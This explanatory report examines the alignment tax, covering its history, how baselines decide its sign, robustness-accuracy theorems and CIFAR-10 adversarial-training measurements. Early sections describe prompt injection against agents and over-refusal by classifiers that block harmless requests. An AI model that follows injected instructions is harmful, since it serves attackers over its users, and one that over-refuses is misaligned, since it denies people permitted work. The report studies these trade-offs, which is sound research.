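# When safety interventions improve AI capability and when they cost it

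## What a safety intervention is, and how its cost is counted

A safety intervention is any change a developer makes to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce harm. Some interventions make a model worse at its ordinary work, some have no effect on it, and some make it better. Researchers call a loss in performance an alignment tax, or a safety tax. They have argued about its size since the late 2010s because it affects whether competing companies will make their systems safe. Much of the disagreement arises because people count different costs or measure them against different baselines.

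### The main interventions

Adversarial training, the oldest intervention in this report, comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. An attacker can alter a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To defend against this, developers make such examples and train the model on them until it resists them.

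A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of post-training as fine-tuning on sample answers, followed by training on people's preferences. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Refusal training uses much the same methods to teach a model to decline dangerous requests.

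Other safeguards sit outside the model. A safety classifier is an automated check that reads requests or answers and either blocks those it rates as dangerous or sends them to a less capable model (a fallback). AI agents, which are models that can browse, read email or run programs, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Defences include training the model to ignore such text, filtering what it reads and restricting what its tools can do.

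Developers usually combine several safety interventions. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests before release and use filters to check its inputs and outputs afterwards. Users therefore bear the combined cost of all the layers. This can be less than the sum of each layer's separate cost, since two filters may block the same harmless request.

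### Capability and performance as deployed

Capability is what a model can do when it attempts a task. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or exercises. Performance as deployed is how well users' tasks get done with every safeguard switched on, so it includes the effects of refusals, delays and switches to a weaker model.

A safety intervention can make a product less useful without making the underlying model less capable. Suppose a company puts a classifier in front of a model that is good at chemistry, and the classifier blocks one in ten harmless chemistry questions. The model's chemistry ability is unchanged, and so is its score on a benchmark that bypasses the classifier, but a student using the product gets no answer to a tenth of these questions. Researchers call blocking harmless requests over-refusal, or, when a classifier does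 it, a false positive.

A one-point drop in a benchmark score after a safety intervention may not reflect any real loss of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists reasons to distrust small differences: models may have seen the questions in training, rewording a prompt can change a score, and the best systems score close together on many popular tests.

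### Where the term came from

The idea is older than the phrase, and it began as a claim about time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better. Both have the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less, because it has to build monitoring tools, test for longer and reject shortcuts it cannot inspect. The paper draws comparisons from ordinary engineering, such as NASA writing almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

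Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He used "alignment" fairly narrowly, to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that the overview slide applies a tax only to alignment. The slide treats making a system competent as separate work, with no tax.

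Christiano also distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, by persuading developers to accept it or by arranging for them to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding methods that lower the tax on existing kinds. The LessWrong forum's entry on the *alignment tax* describes two extremes, one with no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and one with a maximal tax, where alignment removes all of the system's usefulness and the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

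In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues applied the term to experiments on language models, where its meaning narrowed to points lost on benchmarks. This is quite different from Yudkowsky's claim, because a training method could raise every benchmark score and still leave a careful project two years behind a reckless one.

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at the AI company OpenAI, described three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Alignment also requires researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers, which he calls a development tax. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and by 2022 Leike put it at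 about three. Kokotajlo (2020) had already made nearly the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system can match its rivals in performance, cost and arrival date. How much each of these matters depends on the kind of race. In a winner-take-all race, for example, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by how much more computing the aligned model needs, while answering, to regain the old score. If it has to write two answers for every task and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, it writes three extra answers on those tasks, which is a tax of 30%. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which also counts the answer the model would have written anyway.) The method is attractive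 because it puts a monetary price on the loss, but it fails where no amount of retrying recovers the old score.

### Four places where a cost can fall

For reading the evidence, it helps to ask where in the product a cost would appear.

Training a model to be safe can weaken its other skills, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge of subjects like algebra or French. Benchmarks are good at detecting this kind of loss.

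The cost can be that the model is less willing to answer. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with safeguards so cautious that they blocked some legitimate uses. The system was capable of drawing those images, but for the people who wanted them, the effect was the same as if it weren't.

A safety intervention can require more computing and add delay. A classifier that reads every request uses computing power each time, and Sun and colleagues note that external guards always add some waiting time and make the system more complicated.

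A safety intervention can also delay a model's release or limit who can use it. A developer may hold a model back for months of testing, or open it only to vetted customers. Users without access get no benefit from the model, however high its benchmark scores. Most of Leike's development tax also leads to a later or narrower release, or else to a higher price.

Developers can trade one of these costs for another. To avoid losing skills, a company can leave the model unchanged and put a classifier in front of it, but the classifier takes extra computing and blocks some harmless requests. The company can also mix ordinary text into the safety training so that the model forgets less, but this makes the training run longer. So a study that measures only one kind of cost and finds none does not rule out the others.

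### The baseline decides the sign

In its simplest form the tax is a subtraction:

*tax = score of the baseline − score of the safer system*

A positive result is a cost. A negative result means that the safer system also performs better, and is called a negative alignment tax or, by some writers, an alignment bonus or a safety dividend. The result depends on which model is used as the baseline in the first term, and both a pretrained model and one that has already been post-trained are reasonable choices. Sun and colleagues define the baseline as the pretrained model, but their experiments use Instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, which had already been through their makers' own post-training.

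A raw pretrained model is an odd baseline for measuring the cost of a safety intervention. It was trained only to continue text, so almost any training on human preferences will make it more useful. RLHF usually rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and a gain over the pretrained model may come entirely from the reward for helpfulness.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, states the question more strictly, defining the burden of alignment as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated reference state to a stated safety target. If any of the four is missing, the number has no fixed meaning. The safety target is the easiest to forget. A method that uses less of the resource because it provides less safety has not reduced the burden, so Canale measures lost capability only at a fixed level of safety.

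An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A company runs an office agent that reads email and carries out tasks. It can ship the model with no safety training, an older safety method, or a new one. Both methods reduce the share of harmful requests the agent obeys to 2%.

| Version | Harmful requests obeyed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Tasks completed when one in ten is attacked |
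|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40% | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Older method | 2% | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| New method | 2% | 77% | 70% | 76.3% |

Benign utility is the share of tasks an agent completes when it is not under attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when it is. The new method's benign utility is 3 points lower than that of the model with no safety training and 7 points higher than that of the older method. If one email task in ten contained a prompt injection, the model with no safety training would complete 74% of its tasks and the model with the new method would complete 76.3%. The new method would then be 2.3 points ahead instead of 3 points behind, although neither system had changed.

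The last result depends on how often attacks occur. The two agents complete equally many tasks when attackers reach about one task in eighteen. Below that rate, the agent using the new method completes fewer. This comparison understates the method's value because the table counts a hijacked task only as unfinished, even though the agent may have sent the company's files to a stranger.

The measured tax also depends on whether the benchmark tests the behavior that got worse. If 2 of the 3 lost points come from refusals of harmless requests, a benchmark whose questions never trigger a refusal will show a tax of 1 point.

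The right figure depends on the decision a company is making. A company deciding whether to protect its agent at all needs the comparison with the unprotected model, at the attack rate it expects. If it already uses the older method and doesn't intend to go back to an unprotected model, it needs the 7-point figure.

The same table shows how a real trade-off and a negative tax can exist together. Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the set of options where one good can't be increased without reducing another. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, applies the term to capability and alignment, and calls any option inside the frontier dominated, because another option is better on one count and no worse on the other. With no attacks, the new method dominates the older one because it is equally safe and gets more work done. In that case, choosing between the new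 method and no safety training is a real trade-off, since each is better on one count. Once one task in ten is under attack, the new method dominates both. So a negative tax may mean only that the baseline was poor, with room to improve on both counts.

Safety measures can stop making a technology more useful once it is safe enough. The blog post *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) gives the example of cars. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of making them useful. Once cars were tolerably safe, further safety measures began to make driving less pleasant.

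### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theorems can establish whether safety and performance must conflict under stated assumptions, but not whether photographs or conversations satisfy those assumptions.

A controlled experiment applies one intervention to a model and compares the result with the same model without it. This gives the best evidence that the intervention caused the change, but only for the model, method and benchmarks tested. Results may differ for a larger model or a newer method.

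Tests of agents under attack can measure a defence's gain in security and its loss of usefulness in the same units, as the invented example did, but only for the attacks that the testers thought of. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that mainstream AI research improves average performance, while safety research has to put a limit on the worst case. An average over a few hundred tasks is a fair estimate of benign utility but a weak guide to security, because one new attack can undo the result. Ulurmak and Kurban recorded defence results together with the loss of usefulness. A defence is hard to judge without that second measurement, since an agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure.

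Comparing dozens of models can show whether the safer ones also tend to be more capable, but cannot easily show why, because a rich developer can afford to spend more on both safety and capability.

Records from deployed products are the only direct evidence of the refusals, delays and unavailable models that users put up with. These records usually lack a baseline, because companies seldom sell the same product without its safeguards. Most of the figures also come from the companies themselves.

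## Theorems on robustness and accuracy

By 2018, researchers had noticed that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples often made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Theorists asked whether this loss of accuracy was unavoidable. The task itself might prevent any classifier from doing well both with and without an attacker. Or a good classifier might exist, but developers might miss it because they had too few training examples or too small a model. The difference matters for the alignment tax because spending more on data and larger models could reduce the loss only in the second case.

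The theorems use two measures. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can change each input by up to a set amount, called the attack budget and written ε. In most of the theorems, the attacker can change every feature of the input (for a picture, every pixel) by at most ε. Robust accuracy can't be higher than standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave the inputs unchanged. None of the theorems covers refusals or safety classifiers.

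### A conflict built into the task

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task for which they could prove a conflict. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability *p* and is its opposite otherwise.
- Each of *d* weak features is a random number with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

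Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and *η* is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier is more accurate if it ignores that feature and uses the average.

Now an attacker moves every weak feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, towards the wrong label. This is tiny compared with the noise in each feature, but the weak features now look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite, and the classifier that uses the average falls below 1% accuracy. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip it.

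The proof covers every possible classifier. Let *A* be its error rate, without an attack, when the strong feature is right, and *B* its error rate when the strong feature is wrong and so conflicts with the weak ones. Then:

*standard error = pA + (1 − p)B*

Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. If the strong feature is right, the input looks just like an unattacked example of the opposite label whose strong feature happens to be wrong. On those examples the classifier answers as the weak features suggest, except in a share *B* of cases. Under attack, it is therefore right only in that share *B*. If the strong feature is wrong as well, all the features point to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only in a share *A* of cases. So:

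*robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A*

If standard accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, the standard error *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* is at most *δ*. Because *p* is at least one half, the classifier gets the most robust accuracy for this allowance of errors by making all of them in the conflict cases. That means setting *A* to 0 and *B* to *δ*/(1 − *p*), which gives the bound:

*robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)*

If *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 1%, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases. A classifier that may err in only 1% of cases can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker creates a conflict in 95% of cases, and the classifier again follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

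| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy (*p* = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by 76 points. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training leads to a result near the bottom of this table, with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training leads to the result at the top, where both accuracies equal *p*.

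More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the probabilities exactly. The theorem depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong and on the attacker being able to alter everything that could correct it. It is hard to say whether these conditions hold for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels barely related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. This is evidence that classifiers use fragile features, but not that sturdier ones couldn't replace them.

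People are a counterexample, since they recognise pictures that models misclassify. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people disregard. If so, a model limited to the patterns people notice would score lower on those benchmarks.

### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

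*robust error = natural error + boundary error*

Natural error is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it and change the classifier's answer.

The equation holds for any classifier on any data, so it doesn't show that reducing one part must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show a case where it does. Their inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches after every stretch of length ε. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly makes no natural errors, but the attacker can move any point into the next stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack. The example is extreme because the attacker can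 move nearly every input to a point with the opposite label.

The decomposition has been more useful as a recipe for training. Where ordinary adversarial training penalises only wrong labels on altered examples, Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, minimises a sum of two terms, averaged over the examples:

*loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max loss(f(x), f(x′))*

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output on the original input, and *x*′ is the altered input within the budget that changes this output most. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right, so a classifier could reduce it to zero by giving the same answer to every input. The weight 1/*λ* sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, raising the weight from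 0.1 to 5 increased natural error from 8.7% to 18.3% and reduced boundary error from about 65% to 31%.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a sum of this kind limits how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve. They also showed that, for some data, no tighter limit of this form exists. The theorem requires a loss function whose minimum gives the most accurate classifier, as the usual training losses do. It holds for any data, including photographs, but developers can't use it to work out how much natural error they will have to accept on those photographs.

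### Are the classes far enough apart?

In Zhang and colleagues' stripes, the attacker can always reach an input with a different label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is true of real images. They measured the smallest distance between any two images of different classes in each of four image datasets, with distance defined as the largest difference in any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

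| Collection | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance, training to training image | Smallest distance, test to training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a few duplicate and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the budget, which the theorem requires.

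The proof builds a classifier that measures the distance from a picture to each class and answers with the nearest. Suppose any two classes are at least 2*r* apart. An ordinary picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from every other. If an attacker changes it by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the rest, so the answer stays the same. This classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic and comes from current training methods.

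The premise is that the classes are separated across every picture that could ever turn up, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the collections, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because, in data with thousands of features, sampled points usually lie far apart even when the classes overlap. Tsipras's artificial task would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over 60 times the attack budget. Yet no classifier for that task can be both very accurate and robust. So the distances in the table can't rule out the same conflict between accuracy and robustness in photographs. People can still recognise the altered pictures, which is better evidence that a robust and fairly accurate classifier exists.

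Even if the classes are separated, the theorem only shows that a good classifier exists. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but a developer has only several thousand. Yang and colleagues found that trained networks generalised poorly to new pictures. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network scored 16 points lower on new pictures than on its training pictures, and the gap grew to 50 points when the pictures were attacked. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

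### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already worked out how much more data robustness can require. In their model, each data point has *d* features, and each of the two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre. The centre's value for each feature is about 1 in size, with opposite signs for the two classes. They let the random noise in each feature grow in proportion to *d*^(1/4), so with 10,000 features the noise can be several times larger than the centre's value.

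One labelled example is still enough for 99% standard accuracy. The classifier uses the example's features as weights, adds up the weighted features of a new input and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Most of the weights are very inaccurate, but their errors largely cancel in the sum.

Under attack, the noise in the weights doesn't cancel. An attacker who moves each feature by ε in the harmful direction lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one example, noise raises that sum to the order of *d* × *d*^(1/4), while the useful signal in the total is only of order *d*. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise by √*n*, so the signal exceeds the attacker's effect once *n* is larger than some multiple of ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, again up to a constant, every learning algorithm has robust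 accuracy close to chance.

With enough examples, the averaged classifier reaches 99% accuracy both with and without an attack, so no trade-off is left. This assumes that the classes are round Gaussian clouds and that the learner starts out knowing nothing about their centres. Real images are not distributed this way, and the shape of the data matters a good deal. Schmidt and colleagues found that when each feature could take only two values, rounding the inputs removed the need for extra data. They suggest this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

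The extra examples don't always need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that, in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones produce an accurate and robust classifier. The unlabelled examples are enough to locate the two clouds, so the labelled one is needed only to tell which is which.

This explains why robust accuracy is hard to get, but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear rule to show how the altered pictures added in training can lower standard accuracy even though their labels are correct.

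Suppose the true rule multiplies *x*₁ by 4, ignores *x*₂ and gives *x*₃ some third weight. The only training example has *x*₃ = 1 and the other two inputs at zero, so it determines only the third weight. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit, which sets the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ to zero. Adding a second correct example, with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and the answer 4, changes both of these weights to 2. This reduces the error in the weight on *x*₁ from 4 to 2, but the weight on *x*₂, which was correct, is now off by 2. The second change matters more if *x*₂ varies much more than *x*₁ in ordinary inputs. For example, if *x*₂ has variance 10 and *x*₁ has variance 1, the expected squared error rises from 16 to 44.

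Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, which other researchers had introduced to raise robust accuracy. A developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. They then train a second model to fit the original labels, stay close to the first model's answers on the unlabelled inputs, and keep its answers steady under attack. The unlabelled inputs help because they show which features vary most, and so where a wrong weight would add the most error. If the learner in the example fits the extra example while staying as close as it can to the first rule's predictions on ordinary inputs, it chooses weights of about 3.64 and 0.36. The error is then about 1.5, compared with the original 16.

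They proved that, in this linear setting, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than ordinary training, and that attacks do not increase its error. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, unlimited unlabelled data, and attacks that never change the correct answer. Tiny changes to a photograph plausibly meet the last condition, but deep networks are not linear and data are never unlimited. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, the method recovered a little over half of the standard accuracy lost through adversarial training.

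If a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew. These findings could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite simultaneous work by Min and colleagues, who showed in a simplified model that the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing under weak attacks, but never disappears under strong ones. A later paper, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the size of the training set.

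### Too small a model

A model can also be too simple to represent a rule that is both accurate and robust. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), Nakkiran proved in 2019 that there is a trade-off for linear classifiers on one task, and attributed the trade-off to the classifiers' simplicity rather than to robust training.

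Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, tied the problem to the number of parameters. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. When *L* is small, a small attack can't move the output far. Take a model with *p* parameters (here *p* is a count, not Tsipras's probability) that fits *n* noisy training examples with *d* features each, and fits them so closely that it has memorised some of the noise. Up to constants and logarithms:

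*L ≥ √(nd/p)*

Fitting *n* examples takes about *n* parameters, and with that many, *L* is at least about √*d*. Keeping *L* fixed as *d* grows takes about *nd* parameters. A smooth fit therefore takes about *d* times as many parameters as one that need not be smooth.

The proof is a counting argument. Many kinds of high-dimensional data satisfy isoperimetry, which implies that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one particular smooth function matches *n* noisy labels is then at most about *e* to the power −*nd*/*L*². A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e* to the power *p* meaningfully different functions. At least one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the bound.

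The law requires isoperimetry, noisy labels and parameters of limited size. Gaussian data meet the first condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere, but it is hard to check for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke hoped the law would still hold with *d* replaced by a smaller "effective" dimension, and made estimates they called highly speculative. For MNIST, they predicted that a smooth fit would need 1 to 10 million parameters; in earlier experiments, networks had become robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they predicted 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had at most about 1 billion.

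Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can also avoid the law's constraint by stopping training before the model starts to memorise noise. The law limits how smoothly a model can fit its training data, not how accurate it is on new pictures.

Isoperimetry matters a great deal. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) replaces it with the much weaker assumption that the data lie in a bounded region, and obtains only *L* ≥ √(*n*/*p*). This bound lacks the factor *d*, so a smooth fit may need hardly more parameters than any other fit. The paper also proves a lower bound on *L* of order *n*^(1/*d*) that holds however large the model is. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 features each, the size of CIFAR-10, *n*^(1/*d*) is about 1.004, so this second bound rules out very little.

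*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data whose extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows but still rare. Bubeck and Sellke's full law holds for such data as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger models, the theorem guarantees only that a smooth fit needs at least about *n*√*d* parameters, instead of *nd*. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 features, this is about 55 parameters per training example instead of 3,072. Peter also constructed data for which the guarantee for very large models can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

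Size alone may not be enough, either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In the setting they studied, these models stayed fragile at any size.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust accuracy on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this by proving that a sufficiently smooth model that has memorised noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. But its general lower limit on *L* is again of order *n*^(1/*d*), which is almost no constraint for images.

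### What is left with unlimited data and size

Morris and colleagues asked how much accuracy a classifier would still lose by being robust if its decision boundary could take any shape and it had unlimited data. They compared the boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the most robust one. The distance between the two is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the accurate boundary is smooth. An earlier bound by two of them, proportional to ε^(1/(*d*+2)), is useless for images because it hardly shrinks with ε when the input dimension *d* is large. The loss in accuracy should be even smaller than the distance, since inputs close to the boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

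The premise is that one label becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the boundary. This is plausible for many tasks but hard to verify for photographs. Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras's theorem as a result about linear classifiers, although its proof covers all classifiers. The two results are still compatible, because Tsipras's bound applies only when the attack budget is at least 2*η*, and Morris and colleagues' bound matters most when the budget is small. Their version for finite data needs at least 10¹⁵ examples for ten features and a budget of 0.1, even ignoring constants, so it isn't useful for any real training set.

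*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind language models, on data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. It proves that adversarial training lowers this model's standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

So some of the accuracy loss can be inherent, but how much depends on the attack budget. For photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice, the inherent part is probably small, and most of the loss comes from limited data, limited models and imperfect training. No classifier can protect against changes large enough to turn a 3 into an 8 without losing accuracy.

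## Adversarial training on images: measured losses and gains

Developers can't work out from theorems how much accuracy a classifier will lose on real photographs, so researchers have measured it. They have mostly used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images that are 32 pixels wide, and ImageNet, which has over a million larger images in 1,000 categories.

### How adversarial training works and what it costs

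Adversarial training runs one search inside another. The inner search looks for the change to a training picture that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The outer search adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture. If *θ* stands for the parameters and *δ* for the change, the goal is:

*choose θ to minimise the average of max loss(f(x + δ; θ), y), with δ within the attack budget*

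Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so developers approximate it in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed a common recipe for CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attack budget is 8:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. Work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
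3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds, then update the model on the result.

The worst changes to an image depend on the model's parameters, so the search for them has to start again after every update. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with ten rounds of search, each training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) adds that good robustness often requires a larger model, which also takes more compute to run after training.

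### The early losses and how they shrank

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary network on its CIFAR-10 list has 94.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The robust model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has 87.1% standard accuracy, nearly 8 points lower, and 44.0% robust accuracy, which means it still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack.

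Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained the same architecture with and without adversarial training. Standard accuracy was 95.2% without it and 87.3% with it. With TRADES, which scored higher under attack, standard accuracy was 84.0%. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger early loss on ImageNet, about 15 points.

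More data reduced the loss in standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training on 500,000 unlabelled images to raise standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Standard accuracy was still 3.4 points below that of the original ordinary model, and 4.6 points below the 96.4% reached by an ordinary model that also learned from unlabelled images.

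The extra pictures can be generated. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model had been trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures. With 50 million generated pictures, a large network reached 93.3% standard and 70.7% robust accuracy.

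The quality of the generated images mattered as well as their number. A smaller network trained on 1 million images from the newer generator matched the robust accuracy of an earlier network trained on 100 million from an older generator, and its standard accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The newer images also eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on unseen images starts to fall during training.

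| CIFAR-10 model | Generated training pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best without outside photographs, 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Each robust model in the table beats the one before it on both measures, so the earlier models were well inside the Pareto frontier. Tuning a single method still trades one measure against the other, as with the weight in TRADES. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a parameter of another method.

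To test how far scale alone could improve robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, number of images and image quality. The formulas showed that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of compute, scored 0.9 points higher under attack and almost the same on ordinary images.

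Training the paper's best model to sort tiny pictures into ten categories took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the paper's rule of thumb, training the language model Llama-7B took at most about 40 times as many. The image model's robust accuracy was 3 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' model, but its standard accuracy was only 0.4 points higher.

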